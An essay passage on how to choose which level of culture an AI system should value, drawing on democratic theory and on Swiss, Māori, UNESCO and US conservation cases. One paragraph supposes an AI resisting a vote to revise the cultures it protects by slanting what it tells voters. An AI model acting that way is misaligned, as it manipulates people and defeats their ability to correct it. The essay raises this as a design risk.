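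These are good reasons to use states for many purposes, but choosing a level of culture is one of the hardest cases for them. A state's majority may want its own culture to be the one that counts. By the critics' count, the canton outvoted its more Romansh-speaking communes in the 2001 referendum on the common written language. A state also can't speak for all members of a church or an ethnic group that crosses its borders. Song allows borders to be changed to repair past injustice or help a minority that always loses, so even on her view the state need not make the final decision.

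### Changing the area, the voters or the agenda

Miller makes the problem easier by separating a decision's domain (where and to whom it applies), constituency (who takes part) and scope (which matters are on the agenda). Democracy works best when these match, so that people decide only their own affairs. If they don't, one can change any of the three.

For example, suppose residents of the Lower Engadine vote to have an AI promote Vallader instead of the common written language. This makes the common language less useful in Surselva, where nobody had a vote. There are three ways to fix this:

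- **Constituency:** let people in Surselva vote too.
- **Domain:** limit the AI's work to the Lower Engadine.
- **Scope:** let the valley decide about its schools, and leave the common language to a body that represents all Romansh speakers.

Changing the scope is probably best here, and it resembles the compromise that Romansh speakers have already reached. But someone still has to decide which matters belong together. Miller would choose arrangements that promote political equality and solidarity, and he considers an association undemocratic to the extent that its majority decides every cultural question in its own favour. These criteria rule out some electorates, but they may not be enough to choose between two that work equally well, such as a valley and a canton whose residents get on well.

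Political equality is also a reason for the designer not to fix the level permanently. In a single vote, the minority usually loses. Miller argues that people have a better chance of equal influence over a series of decisions, because those who lose one can win another. People who disagree with an AI's level lose that chance if the level can never change.

### Giving up on a general rule

Valentini thinks the search for one principle is a mistake. Democracy is only one answer to the question of who should decide, and people adopt it for the sake of other values, such as equality, stability and respect for rights. One should therefore ask, in each case, which workable distribution of power best serves the values at stake.

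She tests this against her own experience. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. She felt more wronged by her exclusion from the referendum, although she thought the American election mattered more to her. She thinks this was because Britain could easily have included long-term residents and seemed to be changing the terms on which they had moved there. She admits the second point is open to dispute, since member states always had the right to leave.

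Both considerations help in choosing the level. Romansh speakers in Zurich could easily take part in a decision about Romansh, while a world vote about each village would be impractical. And if parents in Scuol settled there because its school taught in Vallader, an AI shouldn't withdraw its support for the idiom without consulting them. But when the considerations conflict, somebody has to weigh them, and Valentini's approach gives that person considerable discretion. A state has courts and elections to check such discretion, but an AI company may have neither.

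### Starting with the units that exist

The endless series of votes may be a less serious problem than it looks. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) describes a hypothetical monarch who gives everyone a fair and equal say just before handing over power. The people then debate an issue and vote unanimously. Their decision is surely democratic even though nobody voted on the rules, so a decision doesn't have to be "democratic all the way down".

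Existing political units can start a process that later revises them. Communes and cantons could first decide which level of culture an AI should value, and then let groups that feel overlooked ask for recognition. Switzerland did something like this in the Jura, where votes redrew a canton's borders in stages.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson also argue that we can work out who should take part in a democracy from what makes democracy valuable. If it's valuable because it lets people live together as equals, for example, then people who share a social life should decide together. They admit that this leaves some cases open, such as whether a society should be one electorate or two that treat each other as equals, but they consider these cases marginal. With nested cultures, such cases are the main difficulty, because the people of Scuol share a social life with each other, with other Romansh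 speakers and with the rest of Switzerland.

An arbitrary start is harmless only if people can correct it. The monarch in the example gives up power, but an AI might keep acting on its first instructions. If it began by valuing culture at the national level and let village dialects decline for thirty years, little of them would remain by the time people voted to protect them. The units that start the process may also refuse to give up their advantage. For instance, a commune that controls the AI's support for schools has little reason to recognise a smaller group that wants a share.

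### The developer as default decider

Developers already influence the level of culture an AI values, because the data they use often sorts people by country. A company does have some right to decide what it sells. A publisher, for example, can print a dictionary of Vallader but not of Puter without holding a public vote. An AI that offers lessons is much like the publisher, because people can ignore it or go elsewhere. The comparison fails once the AI controls school budgets or can shape what a whole generation learns. The company then has something like public power, and owning the software doesn't entitle it to that.

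Governments could decide instead, but the company's home country and the countries where its AI operates may want the AI to value different levels of culture. An American law could determine which Swiss cultures an AI protected, even though Swiss voters had no say in it.

Companies have asked the public about AI behaviour more generally. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 American adults propose and vote on principles for a language model. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Both projects had to decide which population to survey, though neither was about levels of culture. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of the roughly 40,000 Romansh speakers, while a sample of 1,000 Swiss residents would include about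 five. A company that wanted to hear from Romansh speakers would have to recruit them specifically, which would mean choosing a level of culture for its survey.

### Fixed, revisable or deferential

A developer could fix the level permanently. People would know what to expect, and no temporary majority could remove a small culture from those the AI values. This might be reasonable if there were a right answer and the developer had found it. But one company's judgment may then influence people after the company is gone. If there is no right answer, later generations have no reason to accept the preference of whoever built the system.

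An AI that defers to affected communities seems more modest. Before supporting a language or a festival, it would ask the people whose culture it is. This suits local work, such as helping a village that wants lessons in its dialect. It works much less well for a dispute between levels, where people disagree about which community is affected. The AI would also tend to hear from groups with an office and a spokesperson. It could consult the Lia Rumantscha, but some dialects have no association to consult, and a community's leaders may not speak for its internal minorities. Like an AI that protects only a culture's ability to continue, it would not value the culture's survival for its own sake.

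A revisable level seems the best of the three, because it makes sense whichever meaning of "political" is correct. The level can change as people's wishes change or new arguments appear, and those who lost an earlier decision get another chance. The AI might begin with the existing communes, cantons and language groups, review them every ten years, and defer to residents on purely local matters between reviews. Ten years is a guess, but some interval is necessary because a group can't decide much else if it is always arguing about its membership.

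The rules for revision can also favour one level of culture. If a group needs 500 signatures to ask for recognition, a valley of 1,500 people can apply but a hamlet of 80 can't. A national majority with a veto could block recognition of every smaller culture. It would be safer to let small groups apply easily and protect them from irreversible loss while others consider their case, although this could be expensive if thousands applied.

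The AI itself may be the greatest obstacle to revising the list of cultures it protects. If it values Vallader as an end, it has a reason to resist a vote to remove Vallader, and it could do so just by choosing what to tell voters. Its designer would have to keep it out of the campaign and make its concern for any culture conditional on the process that recognises that culture. The AI could still value Vallader's survival for its own sake, but only while people continued to count Vallader among the cultures it should protect.

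## How have institutions chosen a level, and what went wrong?

Several institutions have had to decide which groups count when smaller groups lie inside larger ones. The Swiss canton of Bern let a region, its districts and its communes vote in turn. New Zealand's government prefers to negotiate with Māori groups above a certain size. UNESCO, the cultural agency of the United Nations, leaves the choice to national governments. American officials use two tests to decide which animal populations the law can protect. An AI's designer could easily repeat these institutions' mistakes.

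### The Jura votes of 1974 and 1975

The Congress of Vienna gave the Jura, a region near the French border, to Bern in 1815, which put a mostly French-speaking population into a mostly German-speaking canton. The Jura was itself divided, with Catholics in the north, Protestants in the south and German speakers in the district of Laufon. Separatism grew after 1947, when the cantonal parliament refused to put a minister from the Jura in charge of public works and one member said the department was too important for a French speaker.

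The result of a vote depended heavily on which area was counted. The Conseil fédéral's *Message sur la création du canton du Jura* (1977), the Swiss government's official account of the dispute, reports that a separatist proposal in 1959 won 22% of the vote in the whole canton and 48% in the Jura, but a majority in each of the three northern districts.

In 1970, the canton's voters accepted a new procedure by more than six to one. It had three stages:

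1. The seven districts of the Jura vote together on whether to form a new canton. The Bernese government or 5,000 citizens of the region can call this vote.
2. A district that disagrees with the overall result can vote again on its own future, if a fifth of its voters ask.
3. A commune on the new border that disagrees with its district can do the same, again if a fifth of its voters ask.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
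|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1974 | All seven districts | 36,802 for a new canton, 34,057 against |
| 16 March 1975 | Three southern districts | All three stayed in Bern |
| September and October 1975 | 14 border communes | Eight joined the new canton, six stayed in Bern |

The canton of Jura, with about 67,000 inhabitants, became sovereign on 1 January 1979.

A staged vote reduces the boundary problem because nobody has to decide beforehand whether the people of the Jura are one people or several. The second stage was available whichever way the region voted. If it had voted to stay in Bern, the northern districts could have asked for a vote on leaving without the south.

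But the order of the stages favours the smallest unit, because each stage can overrule the one before it within its own territory. The main separatist movement, the Rassemblement jurassien, held that the Jurassians were a single, indivisible people. In its view, the second stage let a part break up the whole. The Conseil fédéral declined to suspend the procedure, reasoning that the rules put the self-determination of districts and communes above the political unity of the Jura, and that only a constitutional amendment could change them. The movement also wanted Jurassians living elsewhere to vote, but the rules gave the vote to anyone with cantonal voting rights who had lived in the area for three months.

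The procedure also assumed that administrative units were the right ones to call the next stage. A fifth of a commune's voters could ask for a vote, but a minority scattered over several communes could not. The Conseil fédéral's *Message sur le transfert de la commune bernoise de Vellerat* (1995) describes two communes that also had no vote of their own, because they didn't count as border communes. Vellerat, a village of 70 people, supported the new canton in the first two votes but had to stay in Bern. Ederswiler wanted to stay in Bern but ended up in the Jura.

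Vellerat eventually voted 41 to 0 to leave, and changed canton in 1996. Ederswiler had the opposite complaint, but the Jura authorities set aside its last petition to join Bern, because neighbouring Laufon had joined the canton of Basel-Landschaft in 1994 and a Bernese Ederswiler would have been an enclave.

The rules also affected how people voted. Laufon could keep its right to join another neighbouring canton only by voting against the new one, so its 74% vote against doesn't show how many people there wanted to remain Bernese. Before the vote of March 1975, some people moved from the north to the south to influence the result. An AI that used such votes to learn which culture people belonged to would partly be measuring their tactics.

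A later court case concerned who could object to the votes. In 1985, the Bernese government admitted that it had paid organisations opposed to separation about 730,000 francs between 1974 and 1982. The canton of Jura asked the courts to annul the 1975 votes. The Federal Supreme Court rejected the request in 1991 because the canton had not been a voter and had not existed when the votes took place. Individual voters could have challenged the results at the time, but they didn't know about the payments.

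This problem also arises outside Swiss law, because a procedure that creates a group usually ends before the group can complain about it. If an AI's designer draws up a list of cultures, any culture that forms later will be in the same position as the canton of Jura.

### Moutier changes its mind

The town of Moutier voted repeatedly on which canton to belong to. The Gouvernement jurassien's *Rapport à l’intention du Parlement concernant le message adressé au corps électoral* (2016) gives the figures for the 1998 and 2013 votes, and the Conseil fédéral's *Message relatif à l’approbation d’une modification du territoire des cantons de Berne* (2024) gives those for 2017 and 2021.

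| Year | For staying in Bern | For leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2,540 | 2,151 |
| 1998, consultative | 1,932 | 1,891 |
| 2013, on a new joint canton | 1,619 | 2,008 |
| 2017, later annulled | 1,930 | 2,067 |
| 2021 | 1,740 | 2,114 |

In 2013, the canton of Jura and the part of the Jura still in Bern voted on whether to start forming a single new canton. Both areas had to agree. The canton of Jura voted 76.6% in favour and the Bernese part 71.8% against, so the plan failed. Communes then had two years to ask for a vote on changing canton, and Moutier asked for one.

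A Bernese court annulled Moutier's 2017 vote on moving from the canton of Bern to the Jura, mainly because of faults in the electoral register and in what the municipal authorities had told voters. The town voted again in 2021, with federal observers and a full check of the register. Both cantons approved the transfer in September 2024, and swisstopo's *swissBOUNDARIES3D Update January 2026* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

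Revision worked here, since a town that narrowly chose one canton in 1975 could choose another 46 years later. But two governments had to agree to allow the change. Under the plan that the two cantons and the town signed in 2015, a vote to stay would have been final, while a vote to leave still needed the consent of both cantons and the federal parliament.

Belprahon, a village next to Moutier, voted 121 to 114 to stay in Bern in September 2017, when appeals had already put Moutier's result in doubt. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss town of Moutier celebrates historic move from Bern to Jura*, the village's authorities later argued that people could not have made a fully informed decision in such circumstances. Four voters switching sides would have reversed the result. Moutier got a second vote because a court had annulled its first, but no court had annulled Belprahon's.

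The agreement on Moutier also ends all territorial disputes between the two cantons, but people still disagree about the right unit. At the celebrations on 31 December 2025, some activists chanted that the fight should go on. Blick's *L'exécutif jurassien ne dénonce pas le cortège autonomiste* reports that the Jura government answered that the question is closed as far as institutions are concerned. The main autonomist movement has changed its aims. La Télé's *MAJ : défendre la population jurassienne au nord comme au sud* (2026) reports that the movement warned in September 2026 that the Bernese Jura could gradually become part of a larger bilingual region centred on Biel.

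A vote on territory has to put everyone in one canton or the other, so the 45% of Moutier's voters who preferred Bern in 2021 became part of Jura along with the rest of the town. An AI that valued cultures wouldn't always have to choose between the two, because it could support a Bernese choir and a Jurassian one on the same street.

### Treaty settlements in New Zealand

In 1840, the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The Crown broke many of its promises, and since the 1990s it has negotiated settlements that usually include an apology, money and land. It therefore has to decide which Māori groups to negotiate with.

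Māori society has nested units. A whānau is an extended family, a hapū consists of related whānau, and an iwi is a people made up of many hapū. The nesting is imperfect because Māori trace descent through both parents, so one person can belong to several hapū. The Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi promises "tino rangatiratanga", roughly full chiefly authority, to the chiefs, the hapū and all the people. That promise doesn't mention iwi by name.

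The Crown prefers to settle with "large natural groupings", which usually means an iwi or a cluster of hapū. This is reasonable because fewer negotiations cost less, overlapping land claims are easier to sort out together, and a large group can manage money and property more cheaply. Ngāpuhi, the largest iwi, has more than 100 hapū, according to RNZ's *Ngāpuhi 'no closer to settlement'*, and negotiating with each separately could take generations.

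The Crown tried to reach one settlement with all of Ngāpuhi. On 14 February 2014, it recognised the mandate of a body called Tūhoronuku to negotiate for the whole iwi. Claimants, mainly hapū and groups of hapū, challenged this decision in 15 claims to the Waitangi Tribunal (2015), a commission of inquiry into breaches of the Treaty. Ngāti Hine, one of the hapū, wanted to run its own settlement. *Northern hapu look at options to Tuhoronuku* (Waatea News, 2015) reports that its chair, Waihoroi Shortland, objected to a body that Ngāti Hine had never endorsed and could not leave.

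The Tribunal upheld several of the claims in September 2015. It found that the Crown had failed to protect the hapū's ability to decide how and by whom they would be represented. It also found that Tūhoronuku's structure gave them no effective way to withdraw, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Waitangi Tribunal releases inquiry report on Ngapuhi mandate*. The Tribunal wanted the Crown to halt negotiations until Ngāpuhi had dealt with these flaws, but it did not think the whole mandate process had to start again.

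Christopher Finlayson, the minister responsible, believed matters had improved since the hearings. Waatea News' *Tribunal unsettles Tuhoronuku progress* (2015) notes that about 70 hapū had representatives in Tūhoronuku by then. This is a weaker answer to the claimants than it seems, because they wanted the right to choose the organisation, and a hapū can have a seat in one it would rather not belong to.

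The Waitangi Tribunal recommended that the Crown give information and money to hapū that withdrew, so that they could form "large natural group(s)" of their own and obtain mandates from their members. This did not simply replace the iwi with the hapū, because the hapū would choose their partners but the Crown could still expect the resulting group to be large. A hapū that wanted to settle alone might have gained less than it hoped. The Tribunal also recognised that hapū members needed to agree on how those who lived elsewhere should take part. The Rassemblement jurassien raised the same difficulty about Jurassians outside the Jura.

 

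The recommendation is a compromise. If only the iwi counts, a majority can bargain away the claims of a hapū that never agreed to join, but if every hapū can insist on its own negotiation, the smallest may wait for decades. A later plan, *Maranga Mai*, proposed to change the mandate by giving hapū their own representation and a way to withdraw. The disagreement continued, and Ngāpuhi still had no settlement in 2025, ten years after the report.

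The delay was harmful, but a settlement with the wrong group could have been worse because the Crown treats settlements as full and final. A hapū in the wrong grouping would have had little chance to reopen its claims.

### UNESCO's lists

UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible heritage covers living practices such as crafts, festivals and oral traditions. Under Article 2, intangible heritage is what "communities, groups and, in some cases, individuals" recognise as part of their cultural heritage. The convention doesn't define a community or set a minimum size, so a village or a profession qualifies as easily as an entire people.

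Although communities recognise their own heritage, only a state that has joined the convention can nominate a practice for a list. The state must show that the community took part in the nomination and consented to it, and a committee of 24 states then decides whether to list the practice.

The main list includes practices of very different sizes. Falconry was added in 2010 as a joint entry of 11 countries, which had grown to 24 by 2021, from Ireland to Mongolia. Falconers form a cross-cutting culture, since they share skills across borders but live among people who mostly don't hunt with birds. The list has also included Silbo Gomero since 2009. It is a whistled form of Spanish that people use to talk across ravines on La Gomera, a Canary Island that had about 22,000 residents at the time. Spain is part of the falconry entry and also nominated Silbo Gomero, and the two entries don't conflict.

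UNESCO can mix levels like this because a listing is mostly a form of recognition, and recognising falconry doesn't reduce the recognition given to whistling on La Gomera. An AI with a fixed budget couldn't copy the list so easily, because it would have to decide how much each entry deserved. If it gave every entry the same amount, it would reward countries for splitting their heritage. The Korean folk song Arirang has two entries, one for South Korea (2012) and one for North Korea (2014), while traditional Korean wrestling has had a single joint entry since 2018, a difference that reflects diplomacy more than the traditions themselves.

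Another limit is that the convention covers language as a "vehicle" of heritage, not as heritage in itself. Switzerland could therefore nominate a storytelling tradition in Vallader, but not Vallader itself.

The most serious complaint concerns minorities in conflict with their own governments. In 2010, China obtained a listing for the meshrep, a Uyghur gathering with music, dancing and moral instruction. The ethnomusicologist Rachel Harris has argued that the authorities promoted staged versions while restricting the gatherings Uyghurs organised themselves. A state can thus gain credit for a culture it is suppressing. An AI that took its list of cultures from governments would have the same weakness, and would miss any group that no government wanted to nominate.

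UNESCO does revise its lists. In 2019, its committee removed the carnival of Aalst, in Belgium, because of antisemitic caricatures. In 2022, after complaints about a character in blackface, it removed the festival of Ath from an entry for processional giants in several Belgian and French towns, but kept the other towns on the list. Being able to remove one member of a group and keep the rest is useful for any list of nested cultures.

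### Species, subspecies and populations

Biologists have a similar problem, because a species can contain subspecies, which can contain separate populations. The United States Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species and subspecies. Since 1978, it has also allowed officials to protect a "distinct population segment" on its own, but only of a vertebrate such as salmon, not of an invertebrate such as a butterfly.

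Congress left "distinct" undefined. In 1996, the two agencies that apply the law adopted a policy with two tests. First, a population must be discrete. It is discrete if it is markedly separate from others of its kind for physical, physiological, ecological or behavioural reasons. An international border can also make it discrete if the countries on either side manage the animals differently. Second, the population must be significant to its species or subspecies. Officials consider, for example, whether it lives in an unusual setting, whether its loss would leave a large gap in the range, and whether its genes differ markedly. They ask whether it is endangered only if it passes both tests.

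These tests give a yes or a no, whereas Weitzman's method ranks projects by how much diversity they save per dollar. The tests also need a larger unit for comparison, and the choice of that unit can determine the result.

The Southern Resident killer whales are a group of fewer than a hundred that spends much of the year off Washington State and British Columbia. In 2002, the National Marine Fisheries Service found that they were discrete but not significant, because it compared them with all the killer whales in the world. Conservation groups sued, and in 2003 a court sent the decision back because the agency's own scientists doubted that all killer whales belonged to one undivided species. Although the whales had not changed, the agency then found them significant by comparing them with other fish-eating "resident" whales of the North Pacific, and it listed them as endangered in 2005.

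The result would be similar for cultures. Vallader is a large part of written Romansh but a tiny part of European literature, so whether its loss would be significant depends on which level you compare it with.

A named subspecies can also be a poor guide. The dusky seaside sparrow of Florida died out in 1987. In 1989, the geneticists John Avise and William Nelson reported that its mitochondrial DNA hardly differed from that of other seaside sparrows on the Atlantic coast. Officials had inherited the category from naturalists who had classified the bird by its dark plumage. To avoid such mistakes, many biologists prefer "evolutionarily significant units", which are populations with a separate evolutionary history. But they disagree about how much separation is enough and whether genes or ways of life should count for more.

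### Whale clans and chimpanzee traditions

Some animals also learn from each other, and a population can lose what it has learned while its genes survive. Hal Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed in 2004 that conservationists consider culture when they choose units to protect. Sperm whales in the eastern Pacific live in clans, each with its own patterns of clicks. Several clans use the same waters but rarely mix, so conservationists who divided the whales by territory would count them as one population. The clans also hunt differently, and which clan feeds better seems to depend on ocean conditions.

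Chimpanzees have local traditions too, such as cracking nuts with stones. *Human impact erodes chimpanzee behavioral diversity* (Kühl et al., 2019) compared 31 behaviours in 144 communities and found that a behaviour was on average 88% less likely to occur in the areas with the most human impact than in those with the least. The paper suggested creating "chimpanzee cultural heritage sites". Members of the Convention on Migratory Species agreed on a plan for the sperm whale clans of the eastern Pacific in 2017 and one for nut-cracking chimpanzees in 2020.

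These proposals are the closest existing parallel to an AI that values cultures, because people would be protecting ways of life that aren't their own. The parallel fails when the culture is human. Ngāti Hine could tell the Tribunal that Tūhoronuku did not speak for it, but a killer whale can't tell a court that it belongs with the whales of Alaska. People also change their behaviour in response to a classification, as voters did when they moved house before the Jura vote. And classifying people wrongly may be an injustice to them as well as a factual mistake.

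The permissible remedies also differ between animals and people. In 1995, biologists released eight female pumas from Texas into Florida, where the local panthers suffered from inbreeding, and the population recovered. It would be wrong to send Romansh-speaking women from Surselva to Scuol to help its Romansh-speaking community recover in the same way.

### Several levels, revision and the right to object

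| Case | Levels recognised | How the choice can change | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jura | Region, district and commune, in turn | New votes, if governments agree | Voters in units that the rules recognised |
| Treaty settlements | Mainly large groupings | New mandates before a settlement, very little after it | Hapū and other Māori claimants |
| UNESCO | Any size, if a state nominates it | Extensions and removals | Mainly states |
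| US conservation law | Species, subspecies and vertebrate populations | Petitions, reviews and court rulings | Any interested person, but not the animals |

UNESCO was the most open to different levels, which was possible because its entries don't compete for territory. The Jura votes were held at three levels but had to produce one border. An AI would face both kinds of decision. It could record the songs of Scuol and of all Switzerland without choosing between them, but a school has to choose which languages to teach in.

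The right to object mattered most where a decision was hard to reverse. Ngāti Hine could go to a tribunal before any settlement became final, although the tribunal could only recommend a halt. American conservation groups could go to a court that had the power to overturn the agency's decision. Vellerat had no such tribunal or court, and it waited about twenty years for a border that all 41 of its voters wanted.
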